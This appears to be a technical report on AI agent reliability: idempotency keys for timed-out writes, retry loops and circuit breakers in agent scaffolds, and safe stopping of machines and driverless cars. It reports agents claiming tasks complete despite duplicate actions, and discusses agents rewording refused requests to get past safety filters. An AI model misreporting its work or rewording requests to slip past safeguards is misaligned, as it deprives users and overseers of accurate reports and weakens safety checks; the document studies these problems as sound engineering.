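*VL Norm* (2025) reports that neither technique helped when a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve arithmetic puzzles. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because the model was no longer penalised for exceeding the limit. The gradual penalty led to the shortest, which left the model less room to explore. The first result fits Orseau and Armstrong's warning that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. DAPO's larger model was working on competition problems that need long solutions, where wrongly penalising a good answer probably does more harm. The best way to handle truncated answers may well depend on how often they would have been correct, which a developer can estimate by letting a sample of them finish.

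## Timed-out actions that happen twice

Time limits also apply to single requests. When an agent asks an outside service to charge a customer's card and no reply arrives within, say, 30 seconds, the scaffold stops waiting and reports a timeout. The agent doesn't know whether the service has charged the card, but it has to decide whether to send the request again.

### One error message, three possible outcomes

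A write is a request that changes something. When a write times out, the agent can't tell from the timeout which of three things happened. The request may have been lost before it reached the service. The service may have carried out the request but the reply was lost, which is called a lost acknowledgement. Or the request may still be in progress and take effect later, which is called a late commit.

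The table adapts one from Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, and shows how many times the action ends up happening.

| What the agent does next | Request never ran | Done, but reply lost | Still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends it again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends it again with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row has a 1 in every column. A service that supports these keys (the labels described earlier) stores each key with the result of its action. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action.

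Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key is harmless. An agent that retries without either assurance may still avoid a duplicate by luck, as the first column shows, so a test that only counts duplicates will miss some bad decisions.

Many developers use another approach, called verify-before-retry. After a timeout, the agent lists the customer's recent charges and resends the request only if the charge isn't there. This works if the acknowledgement was lost, but it can fail if the request is still under way.

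### Why checking first can't always work

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking solves this problem in general. The timeline below is based on one of Li's test runs, in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish a single announcement on a simulated social network. The request's 90-second delay is from the test, and the other times are illustrative.

| Time | What the agent does | Posts if the request was lost | Posts if it was delayed |
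|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the post | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | Receives a timeout | 0 | 0 |
| 35 s | Lists recent posts and finds nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 40 s | Sends the post again and gets a confirmation | 1 | 1 |
| 90 s | Has moved on to other work | 1 | 2 |

When the agent decides to resend, the last two columns are still identical, so it cannot tell which case it is in.

Li's first proposition extends this to every possible rule for handling timeouts when the service doesn't support keys. If a rule relies on what the agent can observe and always finishes the job when the request was lost, it must resend the request within some time T after the timeout, because resending is the only way to finish a lost job. Suppose the original request was only delayed and lands more than T after the timeout. Until the agent resends, it sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it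 resends in this case too, and the action happens twice. A rule that waits longer before resending has a larger T, but it fails in the same way when the delay is longer still.

The proof does not apply to an agent that doesn't always finish the job, for example one that sometimes asks a person to investigate. It also does not apply if the service promises that no request will take effect after a certain time. The agent can then wait until that time has passed, plus any lag in the service's listings, and check once whether the request took effect. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

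### Why a key can

If the agent had put the label "launch-post-17" on both its first request at 0 seconds and its second at 40 seconds, the service would have published the announcement from the second request and stored the label. When the first request arrived at 90 seconds, the service would have found the label already stored and published nothing.

Li's second proposition is that an action runs exactly once if the agent keeps resending the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation. The action can't run more than once, because the service acts on each key only once. It must run at least once, because otherwise there would be nothing to confirm. The argument doesn't depend on how late the copies of the request arrive or in what order.

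Idempotency keys depend on the service, which has to remember them for longer than the longest delay. If it stops halfway through a batch, it also has to continue from that point when the request comes again. The agent has to include the key in the first request, because adding one to the retry doesn't help if the original was sent without it.

### What agents did in the tests

Li built a test environment called LIMBO with six simulated services for social media, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. The agents received twelve types of task, such as billing several customers for an invoice or announcing a release on two platforms. Each task's instructions ended by asking that every action happen exactly once. An agent could look things up, wait, or ask a simulated operator, who checked what had happened and answered after 15 simulated minutes.

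The environment could inject twelve kinds of fault. Besides the three outcomes above, these included error messages for actions that had succeeded, batches that stopped halfway, and redelivery, in which the network delivers a successful request twice. A ledger recorded every real effect, and a program checked the ledger against the task. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal scaffold and three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI).

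When acknowledgements were lost, the six frontier models produced duplicates in only 0.5 percent of episodes, because they nearly always checked before resending. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, produced duplicates in 18 percent. But under late commits, the frontier models produced duplicates in 56 percent of episodes, ranging from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7.

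In 123 late-commit episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and every one still ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these involved services that are slow to list completed actions. For example, a sent email could take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. If a request times out at 30 seconds but the email goes out at 90, it won't appear in the folder until 210. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout checks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again. It needed to wait two minutes from when the email went out, but it had no way of knowing when that was.

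Redelivery led to duplicates in 74 percent of the frontier models' episodes. The agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate, and only a key in the first request can prevent one. The rates for the individual frontier models were almost identical because the result depended on whether the service accepted keys. In Li's standard set-up, only billing and one of the social platforms accepted them, so the 74 percent mostly reflects the mix of services.

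Li also estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from each part of the system. When an immediate check could show whether the action had gone through, the choice of model accounted for 53 percent. When it couldn't, the model accounted for only 8 percent, and 81 percent came from the tool contract, which is what the service offers its callers, such as keys and up-to-date listings. The scaffold accounted for at most 3 percent, but Li gave all the scaffolds the same instructions and restricted them to the test tools, which removed some of their usual differences.

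Surprisingly, agents did better when they had no way to check whether a write had gone through. After a fault that left the outcome unclear, frontier models duplicated 13 percent of the writes they couldn't look up, compared with about 30 percent of those they could. They usually asked the operator when they had no listing to consult, but they trusted a listing when they had one, even when it couldn't show a request that was still under way. Li's operator always answered truthfully, but a busy person on call at night may not always give a correct answer.

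Users would rarely have learned about the duplicates from the agents' reports. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, and in 80 percent they also listed no action as uncertain. Some agents had no sign of a problem, particularly after a redelivery. But an agent that has resent a request after a timeout has enough information to report that the first attempt might still go through.

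The instruction to do everything exactly once also reduced duplicates. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58 to 71 percent for late commits. Most real instructions don't contain such a sentence, so agents in ordinary use may duplicate more actions than they did in the main results.

### Fixes that failed and one that worked

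Many software libraries automatically resend a failed request without notifying the program that called them. When Li added such retries beneath the model, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. Whenever an acknowledgement was lost, the library repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already happened. Automatic retries can also overload a service that is already having problems.

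Li then tested a guard, a program between the model and its tools. It checked before allowing a repeat, attached keys where the service accepted them, blocked repeats that it couldn't check and warned the model when an outcome was unknown. This raised exactly-once success for MAI-Code from 59 to 76 percent. It made little difference to the stronger models, which already checked before retrying, and it made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late commits. The guard had notified the model that it would check before any identical retry. This was misleading, because the guard couldn't detect requests under way any better than the model could. The model then consulted the operator in 3 percent of these cases, down from 12, and its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent.

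No program on the agent's side could have done much better with these services. Li tested a hypothetical guard with information on every request still under way, and even that guard reached only 87 percent, mainly because it couldn't prevent redelivery.

Changing the services worked much better. When every write that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, the agents included one in 98 percent of episodes without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. When the guard also attached keys, exactly-once success reached 99 percent. Under late commits, agents resent a request with its original key 432 times, and none caused a duplicate. The failures came from 56 resends where the first request had no key, and two where the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

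### The cost of waiting instead

If a service doesn't accept keys, a scaffold can wait a fixed time and then check whether the action happened before retrying. Li measured how well this works when delayed requests always take effect after 90 seconds, and when the delay varies between 40 seconds and two hours. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which every action happened exactly once and the average episode length in simulated minutes.

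| Approach | 90 s delay: success | Minutes | Varying delay: success | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 39 | 2.9 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43 | 3.2 | 42 | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99 | 3.8 | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99 | 6.2 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | | 84 | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93 | 1.5 | 94 | 1.5 |

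Waiting works very well when the longest delay is short and known. A two-minute wait did slightly better than keys, because agents sometimes misused the keys.

When delays vary, waiting is slow and still unreliable. Half of the delays in the test were five minutes or less, but an hour's wait covered only 82 percent of them. Even the imaginary guard, given the exact time each request would land, needed an average of 19.5 minutes per episode to reach 99 percent, so no waiting rule could match both the speed and the success of keys. Li chose this range of delays, and real services may be faster or slower. The proof shows that any fixed wait will be too short for some delays unless the service limits them, but it doesn't show how common such delays are.

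### How far to trust the numbers

All of LIMBO's services are simulated and most episodes contain a deliberate fault, so the results show what agents do after a request commits late, not how often this happens in practice. The figures for single models are also imprecise because there are only twelve types of task. For example, GPT-6 Astra's figure of 25 percent under late commits has a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 42 percent.

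Li preregistered the main analysis, fixing the plan before the data came in. That analysis pooled all the faults and attributed just 9 percent of the explainable variation to the model. Li later added the split between faults that a check can resolve and those it can't, along with the experiments on waiting, on keys for every write and on removing the "exactly once" sentence. Choosing an analysis after seeing some results can turn up patterns that are due to chance. Chance seems an unlikely explanation for the result on keys, since the effect was large and the second proposition predicts it.

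In an independent test, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) cut off the acknowledgement of writes in twelve simulated workflows. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recovered in 33 percent of the jobs they could do without a fault. Their requests carried keys, but only three of the twelve services checked them. When all twelve did, recovery rose to 97 percent.

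Keys didn't help when the fault interrupted a service partway through a multi-step change. Sah and colleagues tested four such workflows, and retrying with a key on each call never recovered any of them. In one, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked the next attempt. Li's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the service resumes where it stopped, which many services probably don't do.

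*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports much better results for verify-before-retry than Li does. In 300 runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, Mansoor and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with one whose tools checked before retrying and attached keys. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72 to 20 percent in one task and from 76 to 20 percent in the other. But they had told the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li's agents were free to check, and adding a similar wrapper left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77 percent exactly-once success and raised MAI-Code only from 59 to 62 percent. The wrapper seems to add checks that the better models already make on their own. Mansoor and colleagues describe checking as best-effort protection and keys as the stronger guarantee.

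### Keeping the key the same

A key prevents a duplicate action only if the retry carries exactly the same key. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, calls this the most important detail in its guidance. Sending the same key is harder for agents than for ordinary programs, because a model that writes a request again may write it differently.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed an agent repeating a transfer at a simulated bank that rejects repeated reference numbers. The agent crashed after transferring money, and its scaffold restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. When the agent made the transfer again, it made up a new reference number, so the bank treated the transfer as a separate one. This happened in all 10 trials. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect only once.

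A model may choose the wrong key even when it can see the right one. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the original key along with a second, invalid one. Luna retried with the original key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it used the invalid key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. The prompts were artificial, but a tool's log could easily contain the key of some other operation.

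It therefore seems better for the scaffold to manage the keys. Mansoor and colleagues compute each key from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. If the scaffold restarts and recomputes the key later, a different time may produce a different key. Sah and colleagues leave out the time and use the task, the tool and its inputs. That key stays the same after a restart, but two identical actions in one task get the same key. An agent that should send a customer two vouchers of equal value would send only one. If the model rewords an email before resending it, the key changes and the customer gets both versions.

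A scaffold can avoid these problems by creating one key for each intended action, saving it before sending the request, and using the saved key on retries in place of any key the model supplies. In the upgrade job, the key for the charge could be the order number followed by "charge", which stays the same however many times the agent restarts.

Developers who run their own service also need to store past keys and results. AWS recommends looking up the key before carrying out an action, and using a conditional write, which succeeds only if no record exists yet, so that two simultaneous retries can't both create one. It also suggests deleting old keys once the retry period is over. That period has to allow for delayed original requests as well as retries, because the service will treat a request that arrives after its key is deleted as new.

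Some services have a built-in equivalent of a key. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of publishing a software package, where a second attempt with the same name and version number produces an error instead of a duplicate. Where nothing like this exists, the slides recommend including a marker that the agent can search for later, such as a task number in the title of a support ticket. The agent can then tell its own ticket from a similar one a colleague opened. But a search can't find a ticket that the service hasn't created yet, so after a timeout the agent has to wait, ask someone, or risk opening two.

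## Retry loops and the circuit breakers meant to end them

A retry with the right idempotency key can't charge a customer twice, but the service still has to handle the request. If thousands of programs retry at the same moment, a short fault can grow into a long outage. Engineers use circuit breakers to prevent this. Agents make the problem harder, because a model can retry after the ordinary software around it has stopped retrying.

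### How attempts multiply

A request often passes through several programs, each with its own rule for retrying. Suppose an agent needs to check whether an item is in stock. The model calls a tool, the tool calls the shop's order service, the order service calls a stock service, and the stock service queries a database. Each of the four callers tries up to three times before reporting a failure.

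If the database stops answering, the stock service queries it three times and returns an error. The order service then calls the stock service twice more, bringing the total to nine queries. Three attempts by the tool raise the total to 27, and three by the model raise it to 81. In general, r attempts at each of k layers can turn one request into rᵏ queries. Developers need to know whether a setting counts attempts or retries, because three retries mean four attempts per layer, or 256 queries across four layers.

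The database gets all 81 queries only if the first 80 fail. If each attempt fails with probability p, the caller needs a second attempt with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. With a maximum of n attempts, the average number is:

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

The four layers in the example all stop at the first success, so together they behave like a single caller that makes at most 81 attempts.

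| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer (at most 3) | Average attempts, four layers (at most 81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 56 |
| 100% | 3 | 81 |

Retries add little load while failures are rare, so a team could run the four-layer version for years without noticing anything wrong. The load rises steeply only when nearly everything fails, which is when the database can least handle it. The formula also treats p as fixed, but in an overloaded service extra requests cause more failures, which cause more requests.

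### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A network fault holds up traffic for a few seconds. When it clears, so many requests are waiting that each one times out before the service gets to it. Every caller makes three attempts, so 2,100 requests now arrive each second. The queue keeps growing while the service spends its full capacity on requests whose callers have stopped waiting. It can recover only if new demand, not counting retries, drops below about 333 requests a second, less than half of what it handled before the fault.

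Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, call this a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger is gone. In a passage that Brooker (2021) quotes, they treat the feedback loop as the root cause because many triggers can start the same loop. Fixing the network fault in the example would leave the service just as exposed to a sudden rush of customers.

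The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* explains that getting out of this state takes a strong intervention, such as a restart or a drastic cut in load. Engineers may therefore have to stop a running service to make it useful again.

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for failures of this kind. They found 21 in more than 600 reports, according to slides by Huang (2022), and the outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Engineers' mistakes accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers. Retry policies were by far the most common reason an overload kept going, according to ziyueqiu's summary of the study, *MetastableFailure (OSDI 22) 论文阅读*. Companies tend to publish reports about outages that customers noticed, so these numbers can't show how often metastable failures happen overall.

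Developers still have good reason to use retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper from Amazon, credits automatic recovery mechanisms with preventing or limiting the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Metastable failures are the rare cases where these mechanisms make things worse.

### The restart at Google Cloud

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows how recovery can cause an overload. A policy with blank fields made Google's Service Control program crash repeatedly around the world. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used the "red button" to disable the faulty code within 40, according to Cyber Security News. Most regions recovered within two hours.

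In us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, Service Control's tasks overloaded the policy database as they restarted. Google called this a "herd effect" in its report, reposted by Ventrata, and explained that the program lacked randomised delays between attempts. Engineers had to limit how fast new tasks could start and send some traffic to databases that spanned several regions. Recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. During the outage, Google said that every other location had recovered but gave no estimate for a full recovery, according to a notice posted for customers in *Google Cloud services experiencing issues impacting GCS products* (matthewnichols, 2025).

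The red button stopped the faulty code as intended, but switching off a fault doesn't control how the stopped programs restart. Agents could cause the same problem after an outage at a model provider. If 5,000 agents waiting for the service all resend their long histories in the same second, the provider may go down again.

### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker in software sits between a caller and a service and keeps track of recent failures. Its three conditions take their names from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed:

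- Closed: requests go through normally.
- Open: requests fail immediately without reaching the service.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, a few test requests go through. The breaker closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

Developers choose the thresholds. For example, a breaker might open when half of the last 20 requests have failed, wait 30 seconds and then allow three test requests. In the stock example, a breaker with these settings would open after ten failures if the database had previously been healthy. If the agent's 81 queries came in quick succession, the other 71 would never reach the database. Later callers would get an error at once instead of waiting for a timeout.

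A breaker can open when nothing is wrong with the service. Suppose a payment service returns an error whenever a bank declines a card, and the breaker counts these as failures. Someone testing a list of stolen card numbers could then trip the breaker and block payments for every customer. Agents are especially likely to cause harmless errors, because they often work by trial and error. A coding agent may find a file in the fourth place it looks, and the three earlier "not found" replies don't mean the disk is broken.

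A circuit breaker can also cut off healthy parts of a service. If a shop spreads its orders evenly across ten databases and one fails, about 10 percent of requests fail. A shared breaker with a 5 percent threshold would block requests to all ten databases, while one with a 50 percent threshold would never open, and callers would keep sending requests to the broken database. Giving each database its own breaker solves this, but each breaker then handles less traffic and takes longer to detect a fault.

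Finally, circuit breakers can overload a recovering service by sending it many requests at once. If 1,000 callers each have a breaker that opened in the same second, all of them will start testing the service 30 seconds later. With three tests each, the service gets 3,000 requests at once. If it handles those, it then gets everyone's normal traffic. Randomizing the waiting period slightly and restoring traffic gradually would reduce both surges.

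An open breaker also leaves the agent to decide what to do next. In the upgrade job, an agent that can't open a ticket might sensibly continue with the deployment, or it might try to email support staff. A developer who wants the job to pause there has to build that into the scaffold or the instructions.

### What a model does after a failure

Claude Code retries many temporary failures up to 10 times before showing an error, according to Anthropic, so one request to the model can become 11. If the failing request came from a helper agent, the main agent may start the helper again. If the helper runs three times and fails each time, the total can reach 33 requests, even though each part of the system followed a reasonable rule.

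An ordinary program repeats the same request a fixed number of times. A model can also reword the request, switch to another tool or hand the job to a helper, so a scaffold that checks for identical requests may miss these retries. The model may have no record of earlier attempts if a software library made them automatically. It seems sensible for the scaffold to include in each error message how many times the software has already tried.

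Refusals encourage rewording, and Anthropic suggests rewording to developers. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) began telling Claude to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user when safeguards stop a helper agent, instead of doing the agent's work itself. Retrying is reasonable when the filter has made a mistake and a narrower request avoids the problem. But an agent that keeps rewording until something gets through behaves like an attacker, and the filter can't easily distinguish the two. One narrower attempt followed by a report to the user seems a good compromise.

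Some requests can never succeed. A conversation with the kind of broken history described earlier fails no matter how many times the program sends it. Older versions of Claude Code used up all their retries on invalid security certificates, which someone usually has to fix by hand. They could also resend a request that an organisation's own policy check had denied, sometimes to a different model. Claude Code no longer does either. Anthropic says a policy denial concerns the content of the request, so a different model wouldn't help.

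### Loops in the scaffold

A scaffold can also trap an agent in a loop even when the model has made no mistake. This can happen during compaction, when the scaffold replaces a long history with a summary to fit the model's context window. Claude Code compacts automatically, and until March 2026 it could retry failed compactions indefinitely, according to Anthropic's release notes. Version 2.1.76, released on 14 March, added a circuit breaker that stops the retries after three attempts.

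Another fix later that month shows why a compaction might never succeed. When a user requested one manually, the conversation could already be too long for the compaction request itself to fit, and retrying would not have shortened it.

A breaker that counts failures can miss a related loop in which every run counts as a success. yurukusa, who publishes add-ons for Claude Code, describes compactions that finish without an error but apparently leave the context too large, so the next one starts immediately. The loop continues until the available tokens run out. This is one developer's account, with no evidence of how often it happens. The proposed remedy is still sensible, because it limits compactions to three an hour by default, whether or not they succeed. A scaffold could also check whether the last compaction freed any space.

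End-of-turn checks can also cause retry loops. Claude Code lets developers add hooks, which are checks or commands that run at set points in a session. A "Stop" hook runs when the agent finishes its turn and can send it back to work, for example if the tests fail. This is useful for an agent that tends to finish early. But if the tests need a server that is down, the agent can't pass them, and the hook keeps sending it back to work.

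Claude Code overrides a Stop hook after it has made the agent continue eight times in a row, according to Anthropic. The hook also receives a field showing that the agent is already continuing because of an earlier check, so a developer can write the hook to let the agent stop sooner. A user can still interrupt the agent, because Stop hooks don't run after an interruption.

But the count goes back to zero whenever Claude calls a tool. An agent trying to fix a failing test will almost always call one, so it could keep editing code and failing the test for hours without reaching the limit. The reset makes sense because an agent that is calling tools may be making progress, and a low cap could stop it just before it succeeded. To stop an agent that keeps calling tools without making progress, the developer has to set a separate limit on time or spending.

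Errors from the model's API caused another loop. If an API error ended a turn, a Stop hook could send a blocking error back to the model, which led to another request, another API error and another run of the hook. Anthropic fixed this in a release on 17 March 2026, which also added a separate hook for turns that end in API errors. The new hook can log the failure or send an alert, but it can't make the agent continue.

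OpenAI's Codex took a more permissive approach. Eternal writes in *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* that Stop hooks could previously block the end of a turn only once in a row, but can now "loop forever if they'd like to". Developers have more freedom but are responsible for ending the loop.

### Ending the loop

The simplest way to keep retries from multiplying is to retry at only one layer. In the stock example, this would cut the maximum from 81 queries to three. Retrying at the layer closest to the fault repeats the least work, but the scaffold has more information about the job, including whether the user still wants the answer. Outside services also have their own retry rules, which an agent's developer usually can't change.

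A shared retry budget limits retries across a group of callers. If retries in the earlier example were capped at 10 percent of original requests, the load could rise only from 700 to 770 requests a second. That is well below the capacity of 1,000, so the queue would clear by itself. But during a brief fault, some requests will fail even though another attempt would have worked. One agent stuck in a loop could also use up the budget for everyone else, so each agent needs its own limit within the shared one.

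Random delays keep callers from all retrying at once. If 1,000 agents fail at the same moment and each waits exactly four seconds, the service gets 1,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time between zero and eight seconds, it gets about 125 a second, and the average wait is still four seconds. Many programs also double the delay after each failure, which is called exponential backoff. But the delays have to fit within the time limits of the layers above. If a library spends 15 seconds on retries but its caller times out after 10, the caller may start a new attempt while the old one is still running.

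Waiting doesn't fix permanent errors, so a program should report them at once. They can be hard to tell from temporary ones because the same code may cover both. Status 429 means "too many requests", and it can refer to a brief surge in requests or to an account that has reached its spending limit. Claude Code retries temporary 429 errors but not those caused by a spending limit at a company's gateway. In one retry mode, it also stops when the server marks an error as not worth retrying. Such a marker is better than guessing from the code, since the server usually has more information about the cause. A program that mistakes a temporary error for a permanent one will abandon a job that could have finished a minute later.

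A scaffold can interrupt loops that no rule detects by requiring a person to step in after a fixed number of attempts. In Claude's desktop app, a coding session can send only a limited number of messages to the user's other sessions before it waits for the user to type something. Anthropic raised this limit from 10 to 20 on 9 November 2026. A low limit catches a runaway exchange early but interrupts more legitimate work, and users who are interrupted too often may start giving approval without looking. A job that reaches its limit overnight may also sit unfinished until someone wakes up, which is fine for a report but not for a customer waiting for an upgrade they have paid for.

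## Machines for which stopping is dangerous

Pausing a software agent until a person responds may delay a customer, but stopping some physical machines can be dangerous. A chemical reactor can go on producing heat after its pumps lose power, and a car that stops in a traffic lane may get hit from behind. Engineers had to deal with this danger long before AI controlled any machines, and their methods are a good guide for AI-controlled machines.

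### Gentle stops and ordered ones

Even an escalator needs two kinds of stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a 1989 account of the Washington metro, where a "glide stop" brought an escalator to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) when there was no emergency. The emergency stop is immediate and can make riders fall. The transit authority was so worried about pranksters that it didn't publicise the stop buttons until an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

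In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man who had fallen. More than 20 minutes passed before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later. Stopping an escalator abruptly might bruise a few riders, which is an acceptable risk when someone is trapped but not when closing the station each night.

In a chemical plant, the order of the shutdown steps matters as well as the speed. Suppose a reactor mixes two chemicals that give off heat as they react. Cutting all the power stops the feed pump but also the cooling. The chemicals already in the tank keep reacting and get hotter, which speeds up the reaction and can burst the tank. A safer shutdown stops the feed first and keeps the cooling on until the reaction has died down. Perez notes that under US law, even a court that halts a dangerous workplace has to permit an orderly shutdown.

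Plants have several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement such as pressure still crosses a threshold, an automatic system of sensors and valves shuts the plant down. Relief valves and physical containment come last. Engineers commonly build the automatic system so that a loss of power moves the plant towards its safe state. In the reactor, for example, springs could close the feed valve and open another valve that lets in cooling water from a raised tank.

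### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The table combines definitions from *Stop Categories*, a guide by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, and *Stop Category*, a glossary by the sensor maker wenglor.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Suitable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
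| 0 | Its motors lose power immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Its motors bring it to a controlled stop first | Off | Yes |
| 2 | Its motors bring it to a controlled stop | On | No |

A heavy drum can keep spinning long after a category 0 stop cuts power to its motor. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people away while a machine coasts down. A category 1 stop uses the motor to brake the drum before cutting power, so it may be gentler and quicker. ABB's IRC5 robot controller, for instance, uses the robot's motors to stop the robot and removes the power after about a second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

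Category 2 is useful for a short pause because the machine can restart at once. This makes it risky in an emergency, since a fault could start the machine moving again while someone is reaching into it.

### A car that moved when it should have stayed still

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it tries to make a controlled stop and reach a "minimal risk condition", ideally by parking out of the way of traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term overstates the safety of the stop, since the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

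On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no passengers. Koopman reconstructs what the taxi did next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour |
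| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip made the software start slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good |

The car had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Pulling over would have been sensible after a scrape with another vehicle. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never recognised them as part of a trapped person.

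The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Its programming let it travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help before moving. In this case, help arrived within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged its designers to get cars out of the way quickly. Even Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired, accepted that an attentive human driver would have checked before driving on.

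Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. It told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the car would have stayed where it was with the update (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### Cars that stayed still when they should have moved

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that cars were left waiting for answers in streets that were already congested. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle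 of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a March 2026 city hearing on the outage. The company had about 70 remote assistants. Waymo hasn't published how quickly requests arrived or how long each took to handle, but if each took 30 seconds, the assistants could answer about 140 a minute. If 200 arrived each minute, the queue would grow by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes.

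SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the waiting Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One city employee spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This was an orderly shutdown, like a chemical plant's, but it came late. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it is now giving cars more information about power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

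A similar halt followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped, a traffic police officer said in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road, so a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

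The Chinese news site ifeng says the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers (凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). Wang interviewed an automotive expert who also suspected a communication failure. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), though its cars had returned to some outlying districts in August. China suspended permits for driverless taxis for several months after the incident, San Vicente reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

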